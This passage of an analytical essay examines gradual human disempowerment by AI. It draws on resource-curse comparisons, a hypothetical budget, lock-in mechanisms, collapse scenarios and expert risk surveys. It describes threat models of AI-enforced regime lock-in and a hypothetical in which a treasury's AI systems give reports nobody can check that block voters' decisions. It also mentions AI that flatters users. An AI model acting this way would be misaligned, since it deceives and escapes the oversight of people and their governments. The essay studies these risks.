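| Resource income | About 30% of state revenue | Just over $8,000 per person a year, 1995–2014 | About the same as Oman |
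| Government when the money arrived | Stable democracy with little corruption | Autocracy in a very poor country | Autocracy in a very poor country |
| What people received | A national fund worth over $300,000 per person | Child deaths fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births, 1971–2010 | Infant deaths fell from 263 to 109 per 1,000 births, 1971–2010 |
| Could voters remove the government? | Yes | No | No |

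Equatorial Guinea fits the theory well. The president's circle took the wealth, and most people stayed extremely poor. Oman fits only half of it, since the sultan kept political power but spent heavily on public services. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom the essays quote, argue that the difference arose because autocrats shared more of the money when they faced a credible threat of revolt.

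Norway doesn't fit at all, which the essays attribute to Norwegians having a working democracy, honest officials and critical newspapers before they found oil. The essays also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not.

Smith and Waldner suggest in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the political resource curse may exist only in certain places or periods, such as the years after oil prices jumped in the 1970s. Resource wealth helped the United States and Canada industrialise, and both remained democracies. Oil revenue arguably sustained democracy in Venezuela for decades.

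So government revenue that doesn't come from citizens does not by itself destroy a democracy. This is encouraging for today's democracies, which would already have elections and courts when their AI wealth arrived. Norway resembles a prosperous Case A, and Oman shows that a government can keep its citizens comfortable without giving them political power, as in Case B.

But Norway is only a partial test of the argument. Most of its state revenue comes from other sources, and Norwegians still teach its children, staff its ministries and serve in its army. AI could replace them in all these roles at once. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries and the workers they require, while AI keeps improving. In one respect AI is less dangerous than oil, because a government can own an oilfield and collect the income, whereas AI developers compete with one another. If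 competition keeps prices low, much of the benefit will go to people and businesses that use AI, leaving fewer huge profits for a government to rely on.

### One country's budget over thirty years

Voters could lose bargaining power even if their right to vote never changes. In a hypothetical country, the government starts with revenue of 100 billion dollars a year, mostly from taxes on wages and on what workers buy. Over thirty years, AI takes over most paid work, and the government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income.

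| | Start | Year 15 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from workers (billions) | 80 | 60 | 12 |
| Revenue from AI profits (billions) | 5 | 120 | 372 |
| Other revenue (billions) | 15 | 20 | 16 |
| Total revenue (billions) | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Share of revenue from workers | 80% | 30% | 3% |
| Revenue lost if half of all workers strike for a month | 3.3% | 1.25% | 0.125% |
| Share of household income that the state pays | 15% | 45% | 85% |

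At the start, the finance ministry has a selfish reason to support good schools. Suppose an extra billion dollars for schools eventually raises wages by 4 billion, and the state collects 30% of that, or 1.2 billion, which is more than it spent. By year 30, employers have so little use for educated people that the same spending raises wages by only 0.2 billion, of which the state collects 0.06 billion. Ministers may still pay for good schools because they care about children or want votes, but they can no longer expect the money back.

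Suppose the government wants to postpone an election. At the start, a general strike would stop the trains, close the hospitals, leave nobody to run the ministries, and cost the government 3.3% of its yearly revenue for each month it lasted. In year 30, the strike would hardly affect the government, which could also threaten to withhold a payment that makes up 85% of household income. Leverage would have shifted from the population to the government.

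The AI companies have meanwhile gained the power that workers lost. If one company provides 40% of the AI revenue, its departure would cost the state about 149 billion dollars a year. A minister who must choose between that company and the voters will have a strong reason to side with the company, unless its data centres would be hard to move.

Each person still has one vote, so a government that expects a fair election must still care what people think. Pensioners in many countries pay little income tax and do no paid work, yet politicians are careful not to offend them. Mowshowitz likewise doubts that taxes matter much, and puts more weight on people's ability to strike, rebel or stop working. The table supports this, because even at the start the lost tax revenue is a small part of a strike's effect.

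However, pensioners live among workers who expect to become pensioners themselves. In year 30, almost everyone is in the pensioners' position, and their influence depends entirely on the vote and on whoever enforces its result. If soldiers and officials would refuse to serve a government that cancelled an election, the country is still in Case A. If machines that obey whoever holds office have replaced the soldiers and officials, one bad government could end the arrangement permanently.

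### "Most people have no influence anyway"

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who accepts that humanity could gradually lose control, doubts that most people would notice much difference. He argues that a typical person today has no measurable effect on the economy, elections, science or popular culture. Bankers they will never meet can put them out of work, and algorithms they don't understand determine what they watch. Yet most people are reasonably happy, because they care about their family, friends, work and hobbies. He questions why it should matter to them whether the distant decision-makers are people or machines.

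People can even live better while losing power. The descendants of English aristocrats have lost most of their ancestors' political power, but they have antibiotics and air travel. Millidge also points out that a rich AI civilisation could support trillions of people in abundance by giving up very little. The observable universe has at least 200 billion galaxies, so a billionth of them would be at least 200 galaxies, which would be enough.

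According to this objection, the loss would happen but would not be very bad for most individuals. This is convincing about daily life, which in Case B might feel much like life today. But it leaves out what people can do together. No single voter in Case A could have restored the payment the government had cut, but millions of voters together did. Politicians look after people they have never met partly because those people are powerful as a group. People with almost no personal influence can still owe their pensions, clean water and safety to influence they share with others.

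Millidge also describes two ways people might end up with nothing. A single dominant AI system would have no reason to share anything unless developers had successfully aligned it, and fierce competition among many AI systems would gradually eliminate whatever they gave to people. The comfortable future therefore depends on AI systems' goodwill or their continued respect for human property, and people would no longer be able to compel either.

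### "It could be a better world"

Others welcome the transfer of power. Davidson argues that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. A country with wise and honest AI ministers might have fewer wars, better hospitals and fairer courts, and its citizens could get more of what they want than they do by voting.

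A more radical version extends Greaves's argument about successors that are sentient and live well. A civilisation of conscious AI systems might contain far more of value than ours, even if humans had no power in it.

Both versions may be right that people could lose control without this being bad. But they describe a successful handover, while gradual disempowerment would happen by accident. Competition selects systems that make money or win wars, and such systems need not be wise, kind or even conscious. Mowshowitz accepts that a future without human control could be good, but thinks the chances are especially poor if people lose control unintentionally. The result could be a civilisation without consciousness, which Kulveit and colleagues, following Bostrom, call a "Disneyland with no children".

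It also matters whether people could change their minds. A country could let AI ministers govern for ten years and then hold a vote on whether to keep them. The vote would be people's only way to remove ministers who had governed badly, and people would lose very little by holding it if the ministers had governed well.

### "Good AI would warn us"

Davidson's main objection is that not everyone would lose control. If developers solve alignment, political leaders and company heads will have honest, extremely capable AI advisers. Those advisers would warn them before they lost power and suggest ways to keep it. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so their leaders could probably agree to hold back, especially since they would deal with one another repeatedly and could punish anyone who cheated.

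Davidson also disputes the economic claim. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Even if they did, governments could tax those wages heavily. And because the process is gradual, people could study the problems as they appeared and use AI to solve them. Davidson guesses that a future in which alignment succeeds but all humans still lose power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

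Kulveit replies that governments and companies would align their AI to the institution, not necessarily to the person nominally in charge. For example, Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, still collects money in the king's name. Medieval kings had a great deal of say over its predecessors, but the king now has hardly any say in how much it collects or what happens to the money. Another participant in the discussion objects that the example looks more like a violent takeover followed by a series of surrenders than a quiet drift, since Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne when he defied Parliament.

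Good advice might also fail to change what people do. An honest adviser could tell both insurers in the earlier example that dropping the reviews was dangerous for society, but each would still lose customers if it alone kept the reviews. People might not want honest advice either. Davidson sketches a future in which customers prefer AI that flatters them, companies stop selling AI that tells unwelcome truths, and people treat any warning as an attack on their side. Davidson found this story more convincing than expected, though still not very likely. The high ratings users gave to potentially disempowering conversations with Claude lend the story some support.

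The objection is less reassuring for most people than it seems. Davidson agrees that ordinary citizens could lose their economic and political power, and expects it to pass to a small number of owners, executives and officials. The accountant in Case A would be equally powerless whether or not the people at the top still controlled the machines. Whether they kept control would still affect what happens next, because human rulers could be generous or cruel, and could turn Case A into either Case B or Case C.

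### Where Case A becomes Case B

Case A becomes Case B when people could no longer change the arrangement even if most of them agreed to. Living on payments or having AI write most of the laws is not enough. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave two reasons why a society might be unable to take back what it had delegated to AI: it would have no other way to get the work done, and the system people had built would be powerful enough to stop them.

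People might not notice the moment they lose control of their institutions, because they would find out only when they tried to exercise that control. Mowshowitz separates this "point of no return" from the time when people suffer the consequences, which might be years later. By the time living standards fall, it could therefore be too late to act.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring other things instead, including AI's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, how much popular culture people still create, and how complex the law has become. *The Intelligence Curse* recommends watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. According to the essays, a rise in that figure towards the shares that oil states get from oil, such as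 Saudi Arabia's 75%, would be evidence that the curse has begun.

Each of these signs can mislead:

| What to watch | Consistent with Case A | Suggests a move towards Case B | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| State revenue | Many workers and firms pay taxes | A few AI companies pay for almost everything | Norway's oil money did not end its democracy |
| Ability to do without the AI | Trained staff could take over a ministry | Nobody remembers how to run it | Some dependence is harmless, as with electricity |
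| Police and army | People who can refuse an unlawful order | Machines that obey one office | Human soldiers have often obeyed tyrants |
| Laws | Lawyers and members of parliament can explain them | Only AI systems can interpret them | Laws can become complicated without AI |
| Reversals | Voters get unpopular decisions undone | Parliament votes for a change and nothing happens | Governments also break promises today |

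Reversals are the most direct evidence, because they show people using the power that people in Case B lack. Suppose that twenty years after reversing the first cut to their payment, voters in Case A vote out another government over another cut. The new parliament passes a law restoring the money, but the AI systems that run the treasury report that the change would breach agreements with the companies that fund the payments. No official can check whether this is true, and nobody else knows how to send out the payments.

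## Testing whether a moderate harm would correct itself, persist or grow

In Case A, the voters have won an election but still haven't received their money. If auditors can work out within a few months what the treasury's AI systems are doing, the delay will be an embarrassment in a working democracy. If nobody ever works it out, Case A will have become Case B. If the dispute leads to unpaid rents, riots and a run on the banks, the country could end up poorer and more violent than in either case.

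The outcome depends on whether people correct the harm, whether it would last if they didn't, and whether it would get worse in the meantime. It makes sense to ask these questions in that order, because a harm that people soon correct doesn't last and has little time to get worse.

### Would people correct it?

To correct a harm, people have to notice it, object in large enough numbers and have some way to reverse it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual AI disasters largely leave this process out and describe only feedback that makes matters worse. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, for example, people who lose their jobs also lose political influence, so governments do less to protect the jobs that remain. Jedlička expects societies to also contain a good deal of feedback that counteracts harm, because people who lose something often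 organise to get it back.

People also act on what they believe, whether or not it is true. Customers who wrongly think their bank is failing can ruin it by all withdrawing their money at once. Jedlička suggests that, similarly, whether the public blames AI for a round of layoffs matters more than whether AI caused them. Resistance could therefore begin before most of the harm does. Jedlička calls the extreme case a "social singularity", the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI are strong enough to change how people develop or govern it.

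There is better historical evidence that people resist than that their resistance succeeds. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects were often short-lived. The machines stayed, and British real wages grew slowly until about 1840. American screenwriters had more success in 2023, when their strike won limits on how studios could use AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled and may be better able to organise than the Luddites were.

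The critique is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss strikes, boycotts and revolts but argue that AI would weaken them. The main disagreement is about whether people would react while they still had the power to change anything.

People notice some effects of AI. In the American elections of November 2026, voters passed 43 of 44 measures to pause or ban the construction of data centres, according to Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* (2026). Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot — and They Lost Everywhere*, suggests that opposition to them might be unusually bipartisan.

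But data centres are unusually easy to object to. They are built near people's homes, and Mansoor (2026) emphasises their water use and the heat they give off in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*. The gradual loss of officials who know how to run a treasury has no comparable site where people can protest. A local ban may also just move the data centre to the next county. Aziz Huq argues in Jacobin's *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* (2026) that Americans can't get the federal action they need for now, and treats state and local measures as a route towards national rules.

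*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people can recognise a loss of income or political power, but not a gradual change that AI makes to their culture, because a change in culture also changes the preferences they would use to judge it. Boycotts, elections and public consultations would then offer little protection, since people might never feel that they had lost anything.

This is probably too strong, because people compare themselves with their parents, with foreigners and with old books and films, and they often complain about cultural decline. The argument would be more convincing if everyone relied on the same few AI systems, because people would then have fewer outsiders to compare themselves with.

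People may also notice a harm but give up on correcting it. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a cycle in which officials treat criticism of an automated system as a challenge to their authority, and citizens respond by withdrawing or protesting in small, separate groups. Officials then have even less reason to explain themselves. But people can break the cycle. The Dutch government's SyRI system, which combined personal data from different agencies to flag possible welfare fraud, met strong public opposition. A court ruled against the system in 2020, and the government stopped using it.

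Some safeguards work less well. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a comparison of AI systems under different kinds of government, found that some were merely symbolic. It also found that design choices that help authoritarian rule appear in democracies too, including centralising personal data, relying too much on automation and leaving gaps in oversight. The AI systems didn't need to be accurate or advanced to do harm, so a country that waits for very capable AI before it worries about its institutions may wait too long.

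Finally, people need leverage. In the hypothetical country whose budget AI transforms over thirty years, a month-long strike by half the workers costs the government 3.3% of its yearly revenue at the start but only 0.125% in year 30. If the strikers demand something that would cost the government 1% of its yearly revenue, then at the start the government loses less by giving in than by enduring a month-long strike. By year 30, the strike would have to last eight months to cost as much as the demand.

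Resistance works best early, when the harm is small and people have the least reason to resist. A visible accident at that stage might help by giving them a reason to act while they still could. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats accidents, public backlash and regulation as connected forces that could slow AI development. A harm that develops smoothly might not provoke a response until it is too late.

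Failed resistance can also make things worse. Jedlička notes that a government may emerge stronger after suppressing an upheaval, which could delay change for decades or settle a society's path permanently. Employees and businesses that depend on AI companies might unite to defend the arrangement. Jedlička also warns against survivorship bias, since we know most about societies that escaped their technological traps. None of those societies faced machines more intelligent than people.

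Differences between countries are a reason for hope. Jedlička expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so a loss of influence might not be global. A country that had kept people in charge of its treasury could show others how. Its example would be less useful if competition had already forced most countries to make the same changes.

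### Would it last?

A harm can last even if nobody wants it to. Britain set a standard railway gauge by law in 1846, and most of its trains still use it because relaying the tracks would cost far more than a better gauge could be worth. Jedlička gives this as an example of path dependence, in which early choices limit later ones. Case A could last in the same way if every payment, contract and tax record ran through AI systems that were too expensive to replace.

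Calling a harm locked in is a stronger claim, because it means that change has become practically impossible. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) gives the example of a totalitarian regime that AI helps to survive for an extremely long time. The fullest account is *AGI and Lock-in* (October 2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. It counts a feature of the world as locked in once its long-run outcome becomes much more predictable because far fewer outcomes remain likely.

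The philosopher William MacAskill summarises their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A power that dominated the world could try to preserve its constitution in four steps:

1. Train an AGI system to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. Give the system control of the police and army, or build police and military machines that obey the constitution and consult the system when its meaning is unclear.
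3. Store copies of the system in many places, so that no single attack can destroy them all.
4. As the working copies learn and change, reload the original to check that they still have the same goals.

The last step, reloading the original system to consult it, has no precedent. Americans argue about what the framers of their constitution meant, and MacAskill compares this step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and asking them.

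Copies can also prevent gradual decay. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, explains that a society could keep several copies of anything important and use them to undo unwanted changes. Suppose each of three copies has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted between checks, and a computer restores whatever version at least two of them share. This can fail only if two copies go wrong in the same interval, which has a probability of about

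3 × 0.001² = 0.000003

or 3 in a million. With five copies, the probability of losing the majority falls to about 1 in 100 million. But the calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. If the original has a flaw, or one attack works on every copy, having more of them doesn't help.

AI could remove several causes of change that have brought down regimes in the past:

| What has ended regimes | How AI could prevent it | Reason for doubt |
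|---|---|---|
| Soldiers or officials refuse orders | Machines do their jobs | AI systems might disobey too |
| The ruler dies and the heirs quarrel | Software preserves the ruler's aims, or medicine stops ageing | Organisations outlive their founders and still change |
| A new generation wants something else | Rulers choose the values of AI systems, and perhaps of children | This requires extremely precise control |
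| Rulers misjudge a famine or a revolt | Forecasts and surveillance improve | Forecasts may fail in new situations |
| Another country attacks or competes | One power dominates, rivals divide the world, or defence becomes easy | None of these may happen |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. To show how AI could prevent a succession crisis, MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AGI to imitate him closely, then filling the leadership, police and army with copies of it. A ruler who could also design the population would not need constant surveillance, because people would sincerely approve of the regime. Such a society would look more like Case B than Case C.

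Rulers wouldn't need all these powers at once. A government that can hold power for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Seven steps would take nearly 1,300 years. If each step carried a 10% chance of losing power, the government would have a 48% chance of completing all seven, and it would almost certainly fall eventually if the steps continued. If the chance of losing power halved at each step, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the government would have an 81% chance of never falling.

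A harmful state can therefore be permanent only if its yearly risk of ending keeps falling towards zero. A regime with a constant 0.5% chance of losing power each year would be remarkably stable, yet it would have less than a 1% chance of lasting 1,000 years. To have an even chance of lasting the 10,000 years assumed earlier for Case B, it would need a yearly risk of about 1 in 14,000.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would produce this stability. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, notes that firms, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age biologically, but it also changes and tends to stop working well over time. Hanson is also sceptical that one power would take over the world, and without such a takeover, competition would continue to force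 change. A central authority strong enough to prevent lock-in might also cause it.

Karnofsky agrees that technology is less likely to remove competition between societies than any other cause of change. Competition could still end if the first country to develop advanced AI gained an overwhelming lead, if the major powers agreed to divide up territory, or if settlements in space were easier to defend than to attack. Even if it continued, its result might be predictable, because the most productive and aggressive groups would tend to win. People could then be unable to change their situation even though nobody ruled the world.

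Dictators might also have trouble controlling their own AI. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. AI agents can cross borders, and police can't frighten them into confessing. If AI succeeds economically, it will also leave these states with many unemployed, aggrieved people. This is a good reason to doubt the stability of a regime that can't align its AI systems. But a regime that could align them could use them as police that never refused an order, and its unemployed citizens would then be much less of a threat. Better alignment would therefore reduce the danger of Case D but make a lasting Case C easier to build.

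Frequent upheavals in the past don't rule out lock-in in the future. MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. Karnofsky adds that a society that prefers to stay open would have many chances to change its mind, while a government that wanted lock-in might need only a few years to achieve it. He admits that this part of the argument is underdeveloped. The mechanisms make it credible that a regime could last much longer than past ones, but nobody has shown that its yearly risk of collapse could fall low enough for it to last thousands of years.

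### Would it grow?

A harm that persists may stay about the same size, like the cost of a poor railway gauge, or it may weaken the society around it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The "decisive" hypothesis is that superintelligent AI causes a sudden event that kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects. Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions make society less able to withstand shocks, until one of them triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh worries that institutions could stop working, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry that they could keep working but stop serving people.

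Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with an imagined 2040 called the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens. Governments of every kind watch their citizens, who censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth.

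Moderate harms can grow into severe ones by removing a society's defences against later shocks. In one scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them so distrustful and divided that governments struggle to restore order. Countries busy with their own crises can't organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A country with trusted news, household savings and peaceful neighbours might have recovered from the same blackout within a few weeks.

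One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic shows that shocks can spread quickly, but not that people couldn't recover from them. Help also spreads through these connections, and the pandemic did not end civilisation. Jedlička's criticism applies here too, because Kasirzadeh's scenario allows for temporary recoveries but assumes that they never reverse the overall decline.

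An earlier typology explains why a minor shock can be so dangerous. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a chapter they first presented in 2016, argue that researchers have concentrated too much on spectacular events. They write existential risk as a product:

risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an external danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness that makes a society likely to succumb to it, such as badly built houses. Exposure is the contact between the two, such as a city in an earthquake zone. A small hazard can therefore cause a collapse if vulnerability and exposure are high enough.

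They divide vulnerabilities into four types. Some come with being human, such as the constant need for food. Some exist because nobody has built a defence, as when a country has no backup for its payment system. Some exist because people have built something badly, as when a country runs all its power stations on the same flawed software. Others exist because someone wants the weakness to remain, as when a spy agency keeps a software flaw secret to use against rivals.

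AI could increase risk indirectly. AI surveillance could help stop terrorists from engineering a pandemic, but it could also help a totalitarian regime find dissenters, or make nuclear war more likely by revealing hidden weapons. Unemployment and propaganda from AI could make the public anxious enough that governments rush into harmful regulation and countries become less willing to cooperate. An attempt to correct one harm could therefore make a society more vulnerable to others.

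The formula becomes a simple probability calculation if each factor is a chance. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year of a major cyberattack, a 50% chance that it reaches essential systems, and a 10% chance that society then collapses:

0.20 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.01

The yearly chance of collapse is 1%. If distrust and neglect raise the last figure to 30%, the yearly chance becomes 3%, although the attacks are no more frequent than before. Over 30 years, the difference is large:

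1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

1 − 0.97³⁰ ≈ 60%

All the inputs are assumed rather than measured. If the yearly chance rose from 0.1% to 0.3% instead, the 30-year chance would rise from about 3% to about 9%. "Collapse" here also includes breakdowns from which people eventually recover, so these are not probabilities of an existential catastrophe. The calculation still shows that correcting a harm late can help. If people repaired their institutions after 10 years and brought the yearly chance back from 3% to 1%, the 30-year chance would be about 40%.

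AI doesn't have to be powerful to weaken a society. In one published story, companies replace experts with mediocre AI systems because investors and officials overestimate what the systems can do. Homes are badly designed, blackouts and shortages become common, and fewer experts remain to fix the problems. Eventually, a faulty AI warning system misidentifies balloons as missiles and starts a nuclear war.

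The story's writer considers the scenario very unlikely, partly because a public backlash would probably come first. AI is also much more capable now than the systems in the story. But even good systems can do this kind of damage if people's confidence in them grows faster than the systems improve. The danger is greatest in work whose quality nobody can check quickly. METR also found the models of 2026 to be less reliable at such work.

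### Which way would Case A go?

Case A passed the test of correction when voters reversed the first cut to their payment. The second is harder to reverse because the treasury's AI systems report that this would breach its funding agreements. These facts would help to show what happens next:

| What to find out | Points to recovery | Points to Case B | Points to collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders check the treasury's report? | Auditors can read the agreements and test the systems | Nobody can, and no law can force access | Rival systems give conflicting answers that nobody can resolve |
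| Who enforces a court's ruling? | Officials and police who answer to the courts | Machines that obey the treasury or its funders | Armed groups that obey different authorities |
| Could the state pay people another way? | Yes, after a few difficult months | No, and the existing systems keep working | No, and the existing systems are failing |
| How much could households and services withstand? | They have savings, food and backup power | They have plenty, but only while they accept the arrangement | They would run out within days |
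| What are other countries doing? | Some still run their treasuries with people | All have the same arrangement | All depend on the same fragile systems |

No single row settles whether a harm would correct itself, persist or grow. A country with no backup could still recover if its courts worked and it had time to train new staff. Even with a treasury nobody understands, voters in Case B could still bargain if the companies depended on local workers or feared a foreign competitor. A collapse would need both a shock and a society too weak to absorb it, so the same cyberattack could be a brief crisis in one version of Case A and a disaster in another.

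The government could test how much it depends on the AI systems by trying to send out one month's payments without them. If the money arrived two weeks late, people would know they could replace the systems, and so would the companies. If trained staff still couldn't make the payments after a year, the country would be much closer to Case B than you would think from its elections. If the attempt stopped shops from taking payments and hospitals from ordering medicine, the immediate danger would be collapse, and the government would have to build a backup before trying again.

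## Estimating how likely each part of the range is

The government in Case A can test how dependent it is on its AI systems by trying to pay people without them, but nobody can run a similar test on the rest of the century. No society has gone through any of the four cases, so every published probability is someone's judgement. These judgements are still useful, but their meaning depends heavily on the question asked.

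### What 272 experts estimated

The broadest attempt so far is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times, anonymously, and see each other's answers and reasons between rounds. Repeating the questions lets experts correct their answers if they misread a definition, and anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with the most famous person on the panel. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

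The experts rated only the risks they knew about, from the 24 groups in the AI Risk Repository. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, while in "pragmatic mitigations" they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The researchers deliberately kept the description of the second scenario short, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies from one another.

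The rubric defines each level for ten kinds of harm. Three of them show how it works:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
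| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland, told experts to use the highest level that applied if a risk could cause several kinds of harm.

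Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. Five risks stayed above 10% even with mitigations. The estimate fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous AI capabilities, from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and from 18% to 11% for power centralisation. The other two risks were environmental harm, at 12% with mitigations, and inequality and unemployment, at 11%.

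Power centralisation and unemployment matter most for Cases A and B, and the experts apparently thought that ordinary safety measures would have only a limited effect on them. One expert explained that the companies building AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, which technical fixes can't easily change. The experts were more hopeful about competition between AI developers, where mitigations lowered their estimate from 16.6% to 7%.

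### Agency, reliance and the value of effort

Three of the 24 risks concern AI's effect on people's own judgement and work: loss of human agency (rated by 127 experts on the panel), overreliance on AI (111) and the devaluation of human effort (51). With mitigations, the average probability the experts gave to catastrophic harm was above 5% for all 24 risks and above 10% for five. These three were not among the five, so their averages were between 5% and 10%.

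The experts' comments show that they were often thinking of different outcomes, so an average of their answers isn't the probability of any particular future. One expert cited gradual disempowerment and lock-in when giving loss of agency a 10% chance of catastrophic harm under business as usual and 5% with mitigations. Another, rating the same risk, was thinking of suicides among people who use chatbots as therapists. One expert counted deaths in crashes involving self-driving features under devaluation of human effort, reasoning that these features devalue the driver's attention.

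The oddest result is for overreliance, which came eighth when experts chose the three risks that most concerned them but only twentieth for severity. Part of the reason may be that everyone on the panel could choose it as a top concern, while only those who said they knew the subject rated its severity. The researchers suggest that people who didn't know the subject may have reacted to whatever was most prominent, or that experts were worried about something the rubric doesn't fully capture.

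The second explanation is plausible, because none of the ten kinds of harm is a loss of the ability to think for oneself. The scale has an obvious place for the financial loss when a lawyer files a brief full of invented cases, but not for a generation that can't check what AI tells it, unless somebody dies or loses money as a result. One expert who chose overreliance as a top concern described it as a silent, self-reinforcing process that is extremely hard to reverse once institutions depend on it. Most of that harm would come after 2030. The low severity rank is therefore only weak evidence that overreliance would be mild in the long run.

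Ranks can also make small differences look large. The five risks with the highest average severity scored between 3.44 and 3.49 on the five-point scale.

### What "catastrophic" covers

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) gave the study's definition of "catastrophic", but a reader who remembers only the headline could easily picture Case D. The financial threshold is $100 billion, less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. One expert noted that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost their jobs for a year, their lost wages would reach it, even in a future that was going well for nearly everyone else. Case A would reach it too. So "catastrophic" in this study covers everything from a year of job losses in one profession to human extinction.

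It also does not have to be a single event, although Axios described it as one. An expert who rated fraud used a threshold of $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years, and judged that AI scams had already passed it. Another expert asked where to put losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, which the rubric has no level for.

A given level may not be equally bad across the ten kinds of harm. An authoritarian takeover ranks as "severe", one level below a $100 billion loss, though most people would much rather lose the money. The researchers concede that authoritarian lock-in may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

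Adding the risks together would be a further mistake, because they overlap. If AI helps someone make a biological weapon, the result counts under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Suppose that 18 risks each have exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If they are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

If all 18 would come from the same disaster, the probability is only 10%. The researchers didn't ask for this joint probability, and they warn that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated.

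The published figures are averages, so a few very worried experts can raise them a lot. If nine people say 2% and one says 90%, the average is 10.8%, even though nearly everyone thinks the outcome is unlikely. The panel may also be more worried than experts in general, since people who take AI risk seriously tend to be the ones who volunteer for a survey about it. The researchers add that experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions.

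A reader of *New paper*, an EA Forum summary of the study, raised the separate concern that AI is becoming part of almost everything, so experts may be attributing to AI frauds, wars and blackouts that would have happened anyway. Estimating how much harm AI adds would require a second estimate for a world without it.

Finally, a five-year horizon is too short to distinguish Case A from Case B. In 2030 both might look like a country where AI has taken many jobs and runs several ministries. They differ in whether people can still change the arrangement decades later.

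### Forecasts of mass death

Other surveys use a much higher threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions LEAP, a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of all people die within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the other, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

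| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The same experts gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Their estimate rose from between 1% and 5% because this threshold for harm is lower.

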